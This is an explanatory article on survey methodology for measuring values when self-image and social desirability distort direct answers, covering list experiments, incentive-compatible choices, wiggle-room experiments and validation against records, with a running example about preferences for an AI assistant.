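# Indirect and incentive-compatible ways of measuring human values when self-image distorts direct answers

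## What does it mean for self-image to distort a reported value?

Indirect and incentive-compatible measures of human values are techniques for learning what people care about when asking directly would draw a flattering answer. Researchers, companies and governments mostly learn about people's values by asking, and people tend to describe their values as more moral than their choices suggest. They do this partly to impress whoever is listening. They also seem to do it to think well of themselves, and this motive can distort their answers even in complete privacy. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have developed techniques to get around the problem, including surveys that conceal each person's answer, choices with real money at stake, timed sorting tasks and, recently, interviews by a language model.

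Suppose researchers ask a sample of adults whether their AI assistant should put their interests ahead of the interests of strangers. For example, the assistant might find the last free appointment at a clinic, and could either book it for its user or leave it for someone who needs it more. Out of every 100 respondents, 60 want the assistant to book it, but 20 of those 60 say no because saying yes sounds selfish. Nobody who wants the assistant to leave the appointment says yes. The researchers therefore report that 40% of people want an assistant that favours its user, although a majority of the respondents, 60%, actually do.

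These researchers used direct questions, which ask people openly to report their own values, attitudes or conduct. They hoped to recover each person's latent value, which they took to exist apart from any one answer. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines social desirability bias as the systematic gap between the latent value and the answer a person gives when expecting someone to judge that answer against a social norm. The norm is the respondent's own guess at what a typical member of some relevant group thinks one ought to say. The respondent weighs the drawbacks of going against it against the discomfort of saying something untrue.

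On the AI question, 40 people say no because they want an impartial assistant, and 20 say no even though they don't want one. Their answers look the same, so the answers alone can't separate candour from distortion. The direction of the bias also depends on the company a person keeps. Among people who regard looking after one's own as a duty, the pressure could be to say yes. In either direction, the bias comes from moralized self-presentation, the habit of describing one's values as more moral than they are, by whatever standard of morality the speaker has in mind.

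The word "systematic" matters in the definition because careless errors would run in both directions. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that compare each person's answer with a separate record of the truth, and most of the errors run in one direction. In an experiment around Norway's 2019 local elections, Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a phone or web interview about whether they had voted. By phone, 4.2% overreported voting, compared with 2.8% on the web, and only 0.3% underreported it in either mode. Among Ugandan firms that had evaded tax, 85% denied it. No such record exists for values, such as what people really want from an assistant, so anyone who proposes a better measure of them has to argue for it indirectly, by showing that it works on conduct researchers can check or that it predicts what people later do.

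The bias in a survey total can be small even when many of the people who have a trait deny it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, point out that when people hide a trait, this bias is the share of people who have the trait multiplied by the rate at which they deny it. In the example, that is 60% times one third, or 20 percentage points. If only 12% of people wanted a partial assistant and a third of them denied it, the survey would be off by 4 points.

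All of this assumes that there is a latent value to recover. Blair and colleagues state that their model requires each person to have one true value on the matter, so it does not cover people who have no settled attitude or several true values at once. This assumption is less likely to hold for the AI question than for a question about voting. Someone who has never considered whose interests an assistant should serve may make up an answer on the spot. Someone else may want the clinic appointment and also sincerely want a world in which assistants do not grab appointments, and it is far from clear which of these values the "no" misreports.

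### Why people shade their answers

Bursztyn and colleagues trace social desirability bias to three sources. One is the material consequences of an answer. A person who admits to benefit fraud or drug use may fear prosecution or losing a job, and people may also shape their answers to stay on good terms with researchers who could bring them future benefits. Promises of anonymity do not always reassure people, and their suspicion can be reasonable. The review cites Sweeney's finding that postal code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population. For the AI question, material consequences are probably slight, unless the survey comes from an employer or from a company that can link answers to accounts.

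A second source is social-image concern, the wish to look good to other people, including the researcher. It makes people hide what carries a stigma and exaggerate what earns praise. The last source is self-image concern, the wish to see oneself as good. It can distort answers even when people are certain that nobody will ever connect the answers to them, because admitting that one wants strangers to come second is unpleasant in itself.

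In practice the sources mix, and a question about crime can trigger all of them at once. The two kinds of image are also harder to separate than their labels suggest, because people learn from others what to be proud of. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a review of the economics of self-image, refers to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imagined judge people carry within them. An anonymous web form removes the interviewer, but respondents still judge themselves.

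### The respondent as audience

Blair and colleagues offer a more exact account of when to expect distortion. They prefer the term "sensitivity bias", on the ground that "social desirability" leaves unclear who desires the answer and why the respondent should care, and does not cover people who are simply afraid. In their theory the bias arises for a given respondent if and only if four conditions hold:

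1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning a person, group or organization whose reaction matters.
2. The respondent believes that this referent can infer the answer, exactly or approximately.
3. The respondent has a belief about which answer, or refusal to answer, the referent prefers.
4. The respondent expects that failing to give the preferred answer will carry a cost, which may be embarrassment, a fine or violence.

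If any one of these conditions is missing, a direct question should work. The second is missing for people who trust a survey's secrecy, and the third for people who have no idea what the interviewer thinks. The conditions also exclude other kinds of error. Someone who doesn't make the effort to remember whether they voted may answer wrongly, but Blair and colleagues don't count that as sensitivity bias because the person isn't answering with an audience in mind.

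They add that the social referent can be the respondent. In that case the second condition always holds, because respondents know their own answers, and hiding those answers from the researcher doesn't change that. A researcher who wants to reduce the bias has to change which answer the respondent would be pleased to give, for example with wording that presents a selfish preference as ordinary, or shift the balance between the answers by making the flattering one more expensive.

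### Impression management and self-deception

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction. In 1984, Delroy Paulhus separated two forms of socially desirable responding: impression management, in which people knowingly tailor an answer to an audience, and self-deception, in which they believe the flattering answer themselves. A respondent who intends to have the clinic appointment but ticks "no" because the researcher will read the answer is managing an impression. Someone who wrongly believes they would give the appointment up also ticks "no", but is not lying because they believe their answer.

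This distinction overlaps with the one between social image and self-image, but they are not the same. People can know what they want and still dislike seeing it in writing, in which case they are protecting their self-image without holding a false belief. Paulhus later classified self-presentation into four styles, based on the degree of awareness and on whether the flattery is agentic (I am capable and strong) or communal (I am kind and keep to the rules). The AI question encourages communal flattery.

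Paulhus and others turned these ideas into questionnaires that score how far a person tends to self-flatter. Researchers cannot safely use these scores to correct people's answers, because someone who claims never to take more than their share scores high whether or not the claim is true. A correction would therefore penalize people who really do behave well. Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, the research group's own summary of this work, acknowledges that this confounding of style and content "has yet to be solved". The lab has since turned to an overclaiming technique, in which people rate how familiar they are with a set of items, some of which do not exist. Claiming to know a nonexistent item is a checkable falsehood, so the technique can identify some people who exaggerate, but it does not directly measure how much any one person has shaded an answer about their values.

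### How an answer can work as evidence about oneself

Economists who study self-image assume that people do not know themselves very well, which would explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Bénabou and Henkel treat identity as a set of beliefs about one's own core traits, values, goals and social ties. They build on the psychologist Daryl Bem's proposal that people cannot observe their own attitudes directly and infer them from their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. If that is right, a person can benefit from an act in two ways, through its effects on the world and through the evidence it gives about what kind of person they are. Self-signalling means choosing an act partly for that evidence.

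In a 1984 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, participants held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then heard that exercise changes people's tolerance of cold in a way that reveals an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Some heard that a bad heart raises tolerance after exercise, and others heard that it lowers it. After a minute on an exercise bicycle they put the hand back in the water. Most of them now lasted longer or gave up sooner, depending on which result they had been told meant a healthy heart, although this could do nothing for the heart itself. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe the participants as "cheating on their own diagnosis" and take the experiment as the prototype for their theory.

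People can try to convince themselves through what they say as well as what they do. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who had almost nothing to show for some six years of work, but announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she never would, she threw the sherry in his face. On one reading, she had come to believe her repeated announcements, reasoning that she would hardly make them if they were untrue. On another, she knew she was unlikely to finish but felt compelled to say she would, which would explain why a single remark could hurt so much. To account for both readings, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish deep belief, which drives what a person does and says, from stated belief and from experienced belief, which governs how the person feels afterwards. Self-deception is an attempt to change experienced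 belief by making a statement, and the attempt can fail.

Survey questions about values make this distortion unusually easy. A respondent who says they would want the assistant to give up their appointment gets a little evidence that they are a decent person, without losing the appointment.

Bénabou and Henkel accept that self-signalling depends on some forgetting or inattention, because a person with perfect access to their earlier motives would learn nothing from their own act. But in the model of Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, a person's awareness that they are self-signalling makes their statement less believable without necessarily stopping them from making it. A researcher can therefore record the same distorted answer whether or not the respondent believes it.

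Some philosophers think this apparatus is unnecessary. On the "deflationary" view that Mijović-Prelec and Prelec associate with Alfred Mele, self-deception is ordinary reasoning biased by desire, with no part of the mind misleading another. They reply that bias alone does not explain why people get so upset when someone challenges a flattering belief, or why the standard examples all concern beliefs about oneself, and that the view cannot account for self-deception that fails. The last objection seems the strongest, since a bias that leaves belief unchanged is not a bias. The disagreement also matters in practice. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec had people repeatedly judge their own performance in a categorization task, and the degree of self-deception varied with the financial incentives. If flattering answers respond to incentives in this way, a researcher may be able to shift them by changing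 the incentives, though a sincere and settled mistake about oneself could be harder to shift.

### What the techniques should be able to fix

Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when a person who cares only about the outcomes does best by answering truthfully. If the reply to the AI question determined the assistant's behaviour, a false "no" would leave the respondent with an assistant they did not want, so someone whose true answer was yes and who cared only about the assistant would say yes. A respondent who also cares what the answer reveals about them may still say no and accept the unwanted assistant. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, show that image-seeking inflates generous choices by an amount that depends on the method of elicitation.

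This distortion matters to AI developers because they rely on preference data, meaning human judgements, choices or statements that they collect to train, steer or govern an AI system. They use this data to teach a model which answers people prefer, and to learn what the public hopes for and fears from AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has surveyed the US public about AI and interviewed 81,000 Claude users. If respondents' answers are moralized, a developer who follows them builds an assistant for the people respondents would like to be.

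The table lists what each family of techniques should achieve if the account of the three sources is correct. Several of these predictions fit the evidence poorly.

| Technique | What the respondent does | Bias it should remove | Bias it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| List experiments and other privacy-protecting questions | Reports only how many items on a list apply, or gives an answer that a private coin flip disguises | Material cost and social image | Self-image |
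| Conjoint designs and forced choices | Chooses between options that differ in many features at once | Social image, and self-image if the sensitive feature does not stand out | Self-image when the respondent notices what the choice implies |
| Choices with real stakes | Makes a choice that has consequences | Social image and self-image, by putting a price on the flattering answer | As much image as people are willing to pay for |
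| Predictions about other people | Says what others want or would do | Social image and self-image | Little, provided people project their own values onto others |
| Implicit measures | Sorts words or pictures against the clock | Social image and self-image, since nobody reports a value | None in principle |
| AI interviewers | Talks to a language model that asks follow-up questions | Social image before a human interviewer | Self-image, and material cost if people distrust the record |

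The first row comes from Bursztyn and colleagues, who say bluntly that a list experiment does not hide the answer from the person who gives it. Where self-image is the problem, they recommend questions about other people. They also recommend incentives, but ones that reward accuracy against an objective benchmark, which a question about one's own values lacks. In a real choice, consequences take the place of that benchmark. Their review covers short hypothetical scenarios that vary several details at once, which are closely related to conjoint designs. The same reasoning extends to implicit measures and AI interviewers, which the review does not cover. The row on implicit measures has the weakest support. Blair and colleagues think their theory probably does not apply to implicit attitudes, because a person may be unable to report such an attitude accurately even with every reason to be candid.

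## Does self-image change answers when nobody else can see them?

Whether researchers need these techniques depends on how far direct answers stray from the truth. Where records of what people did exist, Bursztyn and colleagues measure this with the false negative rate, which is the share of people who did something but deny it, and the false positive rate, which is the share who did not do it but say they did. If people are ashamed of an act, such as evading tax, social desirability bias should produce many false negatives and few false positives. The pattern should reverse for acts they are proud of, such as voting.

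The table gives the errors in six of the comparisons they collected, sorted by whether the error flattered the respondent.

| Conduct | Flattering errors | Unflattering errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tax evasion by Ugandan firms | 85% of evaders denied it | 5% of compliant firms said they had evaded |
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 90% of cheats denied it | 0% of honest players said they had cheated |
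| Cheating in an online dice game | 29% of cheats denied it | 1% of honest players said they had cheated |
| Smoking during pregnancy | 18% of smokers denied it | 1% of non-smokers said they smoked |
| Voting in Norwegian general elections, 1969–2021 | 26% of non-voters said they had voted | 1% of voters said they had not |
| Returning money received by mistake | 63% of those who kept it said they would return it | 30% of those who returned it said they would not |

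Among Norwegian survey respondents whom official registers list as non-voters, about a quarter claimed to have voted. Answers and registers still agreed for 96% of all respondents, largely because 86% had voted and so had nothing to hide. The misreporting changed the total only modestly, with 11% admitting to not voting against a true figure of 14%. A direct question that accurate is good enough for many purposes.

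In the dice game, about 4% of players cheated and the survey estimate was also 4%, but only by luck. Although 29% of the cheats denied it, a few honest players wrongly said they had cheated, and honest players were so much more numerous that their mistakes offset the denials. Comparing only the totals would have shown no bias. In the prediction game, 24% of players cheated, but the survey estimate was 2%. The researchers knew only the total amount of cheating in that game, so they worked out the individual error rates using some minor assumptions.

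The question about returning money comes closest to a question about values, because people had to say what they would do when honesty would cost them money. About 65% said they would send the money back, and 32% did. The answers also did little to distinguish people who returned the money from people who kept it, since 70% of the first group said they would return it, compared with 63% of the second. Self-flattery can't be the whole explanation, because many people also gave answers that made them look worse than their behavior did. Some of them probably didn't know what they would do.

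### Separating self-image from the audience

None of these figures shows that self-image affects answers. A Ugandan firm, for example, may deny evading tax because it fears the tax office. Comparing public answers with private ones measures only the effect of the audience, because any distortion from self-image is present in both.

The limited evidence on privacy is also mixed. In one study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, everyone questioned had committed social security fraud. Of the 99 who faced an interviewer, 25% admitted it, compared with 19% of the 47 who answered on a computer. The samples are too small to show that using a computer reduced admissions, but there is no sign that it increased them. In another study, Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder prevented experimenters from linking participants to their choices in several games about sharing money, and found no significant change in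 behaviour.

Researchers who want to isolate self-image therefore tend to keep the audience the same and change how much an act reveals to the person doing it. The best-known example is an experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One participant, the dictator, chose between two options that also paid a second participant, the recipient. Option A always paid the dictator $6 and option B always paid $5. In one version of the game, A paid the recipient $1 and B paid them $5, so being generous cost the dictator a dollar. In the other version, the recipient's amounts were swapped, so A was best for both.

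When dictators knew they were playing the first version, 74% chose the generous option. A separate group did not know which version they were playing, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56% clicked. Among the dictators in this group whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, just 37% made the generous choice.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most dictators wanted the recipient to do well, because anyone who would happily give up $1 so that a stranger gains $4 has good reason to click. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others".

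That conclusion leaves open which of the two matters. The experiment was also small, with 19 dictators in the first group and 32 in the second, and the experimenters could link participants to their choices when paying them. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the experiment, removed that possibility with a double-blind procedure. Participants took their own cash from an envelope and dropped the rest in a box, so nobody could tell who had chosen what. Generosity still fell from 78% to 22% when dictators could avoid the information, and 53% avoided it.

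Even this does not remove the audience completely. Most of Larson and Capra's dictators who looked and found a conflict took the extra dollar anyway, unlike most of the original dictators. Larson and Capra suggest they may have felt less guilty because the recipient could not be sure that they had looked. If so, they cared about the opinion of someone who would never learn who they were. That could be social image, or self-image with an imagined onlooker.

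Later experiments confirmed the basic pattern, but with a smaller effect. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others. Having the option to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 37 points in the original experiment. The effect may depend on the relationship between the two people. Regner (2016) describes a study that gave people a similar excuse after another player had trusted them with money, and found that they repaid the trust as often as they did without it.

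### Other reasons for not looking

People may fail to click because they are lazy, impatient or confused. Confusion is a serious possibility even in games this simple. Bénabou and Henkel cite a study in which 22% of participants misunderstood important aspects of the dictator game. Larson and Capra dealt with effort and delay by having dictators open one of two folders, marked "reveal" and "do not reveal", so that staying ignorant took as much work as finding out.

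Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran a more direct test with 6,421 participants. They kept the game almost unchanged but paid the dictator's $6 or $5 to a third person. The dictator now had nothing to gain, so not looking could no longer excuse selfishness, while a lazy or confused dictator would behave as before. If 60 out of 100 people avoided the information in the ordinary game and 45 still avoided it in the new one, image concerns would account for 15 of the 60, or a quarter. Using this method, they attributed 19% to 34% of the avoidance to image concerns.

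Researchers had often made a cruder comparison between the share of people who avoid the information and the share who act selfishly when they have it. Exley and Kessler point out that this cannot isolate image concerns. A selfish person may skip the information because it is uncomfortable or because it is useless to them, and a generous person may skip it out of laziness. Their own comparison may still partly have this problem, because someone who will take the $6 regardless has no use for the information but might look at it when only other people's money is at stake.

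*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, a large study run in several waves, reports similar results. Participants stayed ignorant 22.5% of the time when dividing money between themselves and a charity, and 20.4% of the time when their own money was not involved and they had to choose between fairness and efficiency for others. When there was no trade-off, the figure was 13.5%. Many people seem to dislike making hard choices about others, whether or not they stand to gain.

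Some of the avoidance is nevertheless deliberate. Serra-Garcia and Szech gave people an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to charity or nothing, then let them either give the contents to the charity or take about $2.50 for themselves. Just under half left the envelope closed. When leaving it closed cost 10 cents, about 30% still did so, which laziness cannot explain. But 10 cents was enough to get many of the others to open it, so their wish not to know cannot have been strong.

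Bénabou and Henkel also cite an experiment by Grossman in which avoidance nearly vanished once people had to actively choose ignorance. They take this as evidence for self-image, arguing that people find it harder to think of themselves as kind after deliberately refusing to look. But laziness and inattention would produce the same result, so the experiment does little to show which explanation is right.

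### Statements made in private

The wiggle-room experiments study choices rather than survey answers, but Bénabou and Henkel describe a field experiment in Pakistan that comes closer to a survey. Researchers offered men a bonus worth about a fifth of a day's wage if they ticked a box expressing gratitude to the US government, which had funded the study. Between 25% and 33% refused, even though their answers were anonymous. Fear that their answers would be exposed can't explain these refusals, because fewer men refused in another condition where the researchers made the answers public.

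In another experiment, 40% of a sample of German university students refused to click anonymously on the statement "I support the destruction of the environment", even though they understood that the click would only send €15 to a charity for children with cancer. They gave up the donation to avoid selecting words that they did not mean and that nobody would attribute to them.

Armin Falk showed some participants their own image while they decided whether to earn money by letting another person receive a painful but harmless electric shock. Those who saw themselves in a mirror or a live video were less likely to take the money than those who saw a neutral video or nothing. The mirror shouldn't have made people feel that somebody else was watching, though the camera might have.

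*What's Behind Image?* also suggests that self-image and social image work through different emotions. In its experiment, people gave less when they had a moral excuse and more when an observer could identify them. People more prone to guilt gave more in the ordinary condition, but not when they had an excuse. When an observer could identify them, giving was related to proneness to shame instead.

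These experiments are good evidence that self-image affects what people do and say in private, but not that it always makes answers less truthful. The men in Pakistan and the German students were refusing to say something insincere, and for many people honesty is part of a good self-image. In an experiment by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, participants rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. An estimated 39% reported honestly, and only 22% lied to get the maximum. Respondents who know that an answer is false may therefore avoid it to protect their self-image. Moralized answers are probably easier to give when people do not have to notice that they are false, as when they describe a value they have never had to act on.

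### Checking a value without a record

No register lists people's values, and even a complete record of their conduct would leave some doubt about what they value, because a business owner who evades tax may sincerely disapprove of evasion.

The technique with the highest rate of admission is not always the most truthful, although researchers with no record to check answers against have often assumed it is. *Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) shows this using the Ugandan firms. When asked directly, 9% of firms admitted to evading tax. With a randomized response question, in which a private chance device disguises each answer, the estimate rose to 30%. The true figure was 43%, so the disguised question appears much better.

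They checked the disguised question with partition validation. Because the question hides individual answers, they used tax records to divide the firms into evaders and compliant firms, then estimated the rate of evasion in each group. Of every 100 firms, 43 were evaders and 57 were compliant. The direct question detected about 6 of the evaders and wrongly counted 3 of the compliant firms as evaders. The disguised question detected about 15 evaders but also wrongly counted about 15 compliant firms, so about half of the evasion it indicated had not happened. Overall, it classified 57% of firms correctly, compared with 60% for the direct question. A list experiment also did no better than the direct question.

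The disguise reduced strategic misreporting (false answers that protect an image or an interest) but increased non-strategic misreporting (false answers from confusion or inattention). Both changes push the estimate up, so a higher estimate could come from either one.

The same thing could happen with the question about the AI assistant, where 60 people out of 100 want an assistant that favours its user but only 40 say so. A new technique might raise the figure to 60 because all 20 people who had hidden their preference now admit it. The figure would also reach 60 if those 20 people kept hiding their preference and half of the 40 who want an impartial assistant misread the question and chose the wrong answer. Researchers looking only at the total couldn't distinguish the two results, even though the second would be worthless for finding out who wants what.

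Questionnaires that score people's tendency to flatter themselves do not solve this problem either. Some researchers use the scores to compare groups instead of correcting answers, and suspect bias when an experimental effect is strongest among high scorers. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that such comparisons are hard to interpret, because high and low scorers may also have different underlying preferences. For example, people who say they never take more than their share may also be the ones who most want an impartial assistant.

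Better tests look for a pattern that only the wish to see oneself as moral would produce. One test compares a moral good, such as wildlife protection, with a neutral one, such as a restaurant voucher, to see whether people's words and actions differ only for the moral good. Another includes a placebo item, a question in the same format that nobody has a reason to answer falsely. Experiments on self-image already use this logic. People tend to discount bad news when they receive noisy feedback about their intelligence, but not when equally noisy feedback is about an arbitrary ranking. For the AI assistant, a placebo item could be whether it should list appointments by date or by distance. If a new technique changes those answers as well, it is probably adding confusion.

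Researchers can also test whether an answer predicts a later choice, for example by asking people about the assistant and then letting them set it up. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, but the choice is an imperfect benchmark because self-image can affect it too, particularly if people do not expect to lose much by choosing the impartial setting.

The remaining option is to validate a technique on related conduct, where each person's answer can be checked against a record. This gives the firmest evidence of accuracy, but a technique that works for conduct may not work for values. It could work on tax evasion by reassuring people who fear a penalty, and do nothing for people who are reluctant to admit a selfish wish to themselves. Failure is more likely to carry over, because instructions that confuse people answering questions about their taxes will probably also confuse them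 when the questions are about their values.

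## Do list experiments and other privacy-protecting questions help?

A list experiment lets people admit to something sensitive without stating it directly. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group reads a short list of harmless statements, and the treatment group reads the same list with the sensitive statement added. Everyone reports how many statements apply to them, but not which ones. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the technique in a 1984 dissertation on deviant behaviour, and political scientists now use it far more than any other format for sensitive questions.

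For the AI question, the harmless statements could be that an assistant should speak aloud, remember birthdays and suggest recipes. The treatment group would also read that an assistant should put its user's interests ahead of strangers' interests. Suppose the control group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.3. The groups differ only by chance and by the list they read, so researchers attribute the extra 0.5 to the added statement and estimate that 50% of people want an assistant that favours its user. A respondent in the treatment group who answers "three" doesn't reveal their view of the added statement, because nobody else knows which three statements they agreed with.

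In the example, 60% of people want such an assistant but only 40% say so when researchers ask directly. An estimate of 50% could mean that half of those who hid their preference were hiding it from the researchers and now count it, while the other half still leave it out because they don't want to admit it to themselves. But researchers would also get 50% if everyone ignored the lists and picked a number at random.

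### How the estimate can go wrong

The estimate is the treatment group's average count minus the control group's. Kuhn and Vivyan, in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, give two assumptions that make it unbiased. "No design effects" means that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the other statements. "No liars" means that people count the sensitive statement if and only if it is true of them. The political scientist John Ahlquist has pointed out that the second assumption is odd, because researchers run these studies when they expect people to lie.

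The list also fails to hide some respondents' answers. Anyone who agrees with all four statements has to answer "four", which reveals agreement with the sensitive one, so they may say "three" instead. This is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when hardly anyone would agree with the harmless statements, so an answer of "one" suggests agreement with the sensitive one. Researchers therefore try to include one statement that most people accept, one that few accept, and two that rarely go together. But the counts can't be too predictable. If everyone knows that almost all people agree with exactly two of the harmless statements, answering "three" no longer hides agreement with the sensitive one.

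In a double list experiment, each respondent answers two lists of different harmless statements, and researchers add the sensitive statement to one of them at random. This roughly halves the variance of the estimate because every respondent provides some information about the sensitive statement. Hoy, Jolevski and Obeyesekere used this design in *Revealing tax evasion* with 2,955 registered firms in Indonesia, and about a quarter of the firms indirectly revealed that they had evaded taxes. Agreement between the two lists makes a fluke less likely, but carelessness can still push both estimates the same way.

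### The cost in precision

The harmless statements protect respondents by adding noise, so list experiments need larger samples than direct questions to be equally precise. Blair and colleagues compared the two methods for a survey of 2,000 people in which half have the trait and direct answers are off by 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is 1.10 points for the direct question and 4.09 points for the list. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the list estimate has about 14 times the variance and would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision.

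Their formula for the variance of the list estimate shows where the noise comes from:

variance = [p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

Here p is the true share of people with the trait, N is the number of respondents, V is the variance of the control group's counts, and C is the covariance between those counts and the trait. With the average values from past experiments, the three terms in the brackets are 0.25, 3.0 and 0.1. Differences in how many harmless statements people accept therefore account for about nine tenths of the variance.

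In the AI example, if a list experiment with 2,000 people gave an estimate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 42% to 58%. With 1,000 people, it would be about 39% to 61%, so the researchers couldn't rule out either the figure from the direct question or the true one.

Because list experiments are noisy, a direct question can come closer to the truth even when its answers are biased. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is the better choice only if the direct question is off by more than 5.5 percentage points. With 2,000, the threshold is 4 points. Of the 264 list experiments they analysed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Even with 2,000 respondents, a standard list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference exceeds 20 points.

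### What the gap between lists and direct questions shows

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017, including unpublished ones, and compared the results with answers to direct questions about the same traits. The gap in the table is the share of people who reported the trait directly minus the share estimated from the list, so a negative gap means that fewer people admitted the trait when asked directly.

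| Topic | Expected error in direct answers | Average gap (direct minus list), in points | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Too few admit it | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voter turnout | Too many claim to have voted | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too many express it | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Too few express it | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
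| Racial prejudice | Too few admit it | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too few admit it | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice based on sexual orientation | Too few admit it | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |

They conclude that the bias in direct answers is typically smaller than 10 points. Individual estimates vary widely, though, and were as high as 43 points for support for authoritarian regimes. They were surprised to find no gap for prejudice, and suggest that either the list gives people too little protection on this subject or people really hold the views they report. They also warn that lists are too noisy to detect moderate biases, so the data rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most cases but not smaller ones.

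Self-image offers another explanation. A list experiment can only reveal answers that people were hiding from somebody else. If respondents can't admit a prejudice to themselves, they will deny it when asked directly and leave it out of their count, so both methods will give the same wrong figure. Blair and colleagues identify whose judgement people might fear on each topic. They include the respondents' own judgement for prejudice and turnout, but not for vote buying or authoritarian regimes, where the gaps between the two methods are clearest.

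This pattern fits the self-image explanation but only weakly supports it, because there are only four topics and they differ in many other ways, including how dangerous an honest answer could be. The explanation is also incomplete, because Blair and colleagues expected people to hide prejudice from the interviewer too, and a list should have removed that part of the bias. If the lists worked as intended, the lack of a gap suggests that people weren't hiding much from interviewers, but it doesn't show whether they were honest with themselves.

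Opposite biases can also cancel out. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, give the example of Donald Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 US election, which Democrats might be reluctant to admit believing and Republicans to admit disbelieving. On the AI question, half of a sample might understate their wish for a partial assistant by 10 points because it sounds selfish, while the other half overstate it by 10 points because they think people should look after their own. The list and the direct question would then give the same total, although 10% of the sample had answered the direct question falsely. In Hatz and Randahl's simulations, such differences pushed estimates of the bias towards zero and could make a standard test wrongly indicate that the list had failed. They suspect that researchers have left some of these experiments unpublished as a result.

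There is little evidence on whether list experiments help with questions about moral values. Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk used one to study support for same-sex marriage and found no statistically significant bias in direct answers. Economists have also started using list experiments to measure preferences. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 field study by John List that uses one to value goods with no market price. Researchers have no record of people's true preferences, so these studies are subject to whatever errors the technique makes when it measures conduct that can be checked.

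### How careless answers distort a count

Counting items on a list takes more effort than answering yes or no, and some people don't make that effort. If they pick a number at random, their answers will average 1.5 on a list of three statements, where the range is zero to three, and 2 on a list of four, where it is zero to four. The difference of 0.5 makes it look as if half of them have the trait, whatever the fourth statement is.

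Suppose that 10% of people have a trait and 10% of respondents answer at random. Out of every 100 people, the 90 careful ones contribute 9 to the estimate and the 10 careless ones contribute 5, so the expected result is 14%, even though nobody has become more candid. A researcher who had got 8% from a direct question might conclude that the list had revealed hidden cases.

Random answers matter less for a trait that about half of people have. In the AI example, if 10% of respondents answered at random and everyone else repeated their direct answer, the estimate would rise only from 40% to 41%. Other shortcuts distort the estimate more. People who always choose the highest number answer "three" on the short list and "four" on the long one, as if they all had the trait. If one respondent in six did this, the estimate would rise from 40% to 50%. People who give the same number regardless of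 the list's length would lower it.

There is good evidence of such errors. Kuhn and Vivyan describe a placebo test by Riambau and Ostwald, in which the added statement was true of nobody in the sample. The estimates should have been zero, but they were positive. Kramon and Weghorst asked people about harmless topics both directly and on a list. In 60% of cases the count didn't match the direct answers, and mismatches were more common among people with weaker reading and number skills.

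### Checking lists against records

Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that have checked list experiments against records of what each respondent did. In one, Kuhn and Vivyan studied voting in New Zealand and London after the 2017 general elections. In New Zealand, the harmless items included discussing the election with family or friends and watching the results come in. The London list also included things a disengaged voter might do, such as avoiding the leaders' debates, to make not voting seem more acceptable. The researchers then checked the official electoral rolls to see whether 3,451 people in New Zealand and 2,595 in London had voted.

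The other is the Ugandan tax study by Markhof and colleagues. Both teams used partition validation, and the table compares their results.

| Survey and method | People with the trait whom it missed | People without the trait whom it wrongly counted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not voting, New Zealand: direct question | 29% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Not voting, New Zealand: list | 39% | 7.5% | 91% |
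| Not voting, London: direct question | 27% | 1.5% | 95% |
| Not voting, London: list | 43% | 7.9% | 87% |
| Tax evasion, Uganda: direct question | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| Tax evasion, Uganda: list | 75% | 16% | 59% |

In both voting studies, the list gave a higher estimate of non-voting than the direct question, closer to the population rate. The lists raised the estimate by wrongly counting some voters as non-voters, not by detecting more actual non-voters. Voters were so numerous that a small error rate among them had a large effect. Both lists also passed the usual statistical checks, so without the individual records, Kuhn and Vivyan would have had good reason to prefer them.

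The figures for missed non-voters are imprecise because few people in either sample were non-voters. In New Zealand, the share that the list missed could be anything from 6% to 73%, so the list may have helped some non-voters answer honestly without this showing in the results. The evidence that the list was less accurate overall is stronger, because the differences of 7 points in New Zealand and 8 points in London are unlikely to be due to chance.

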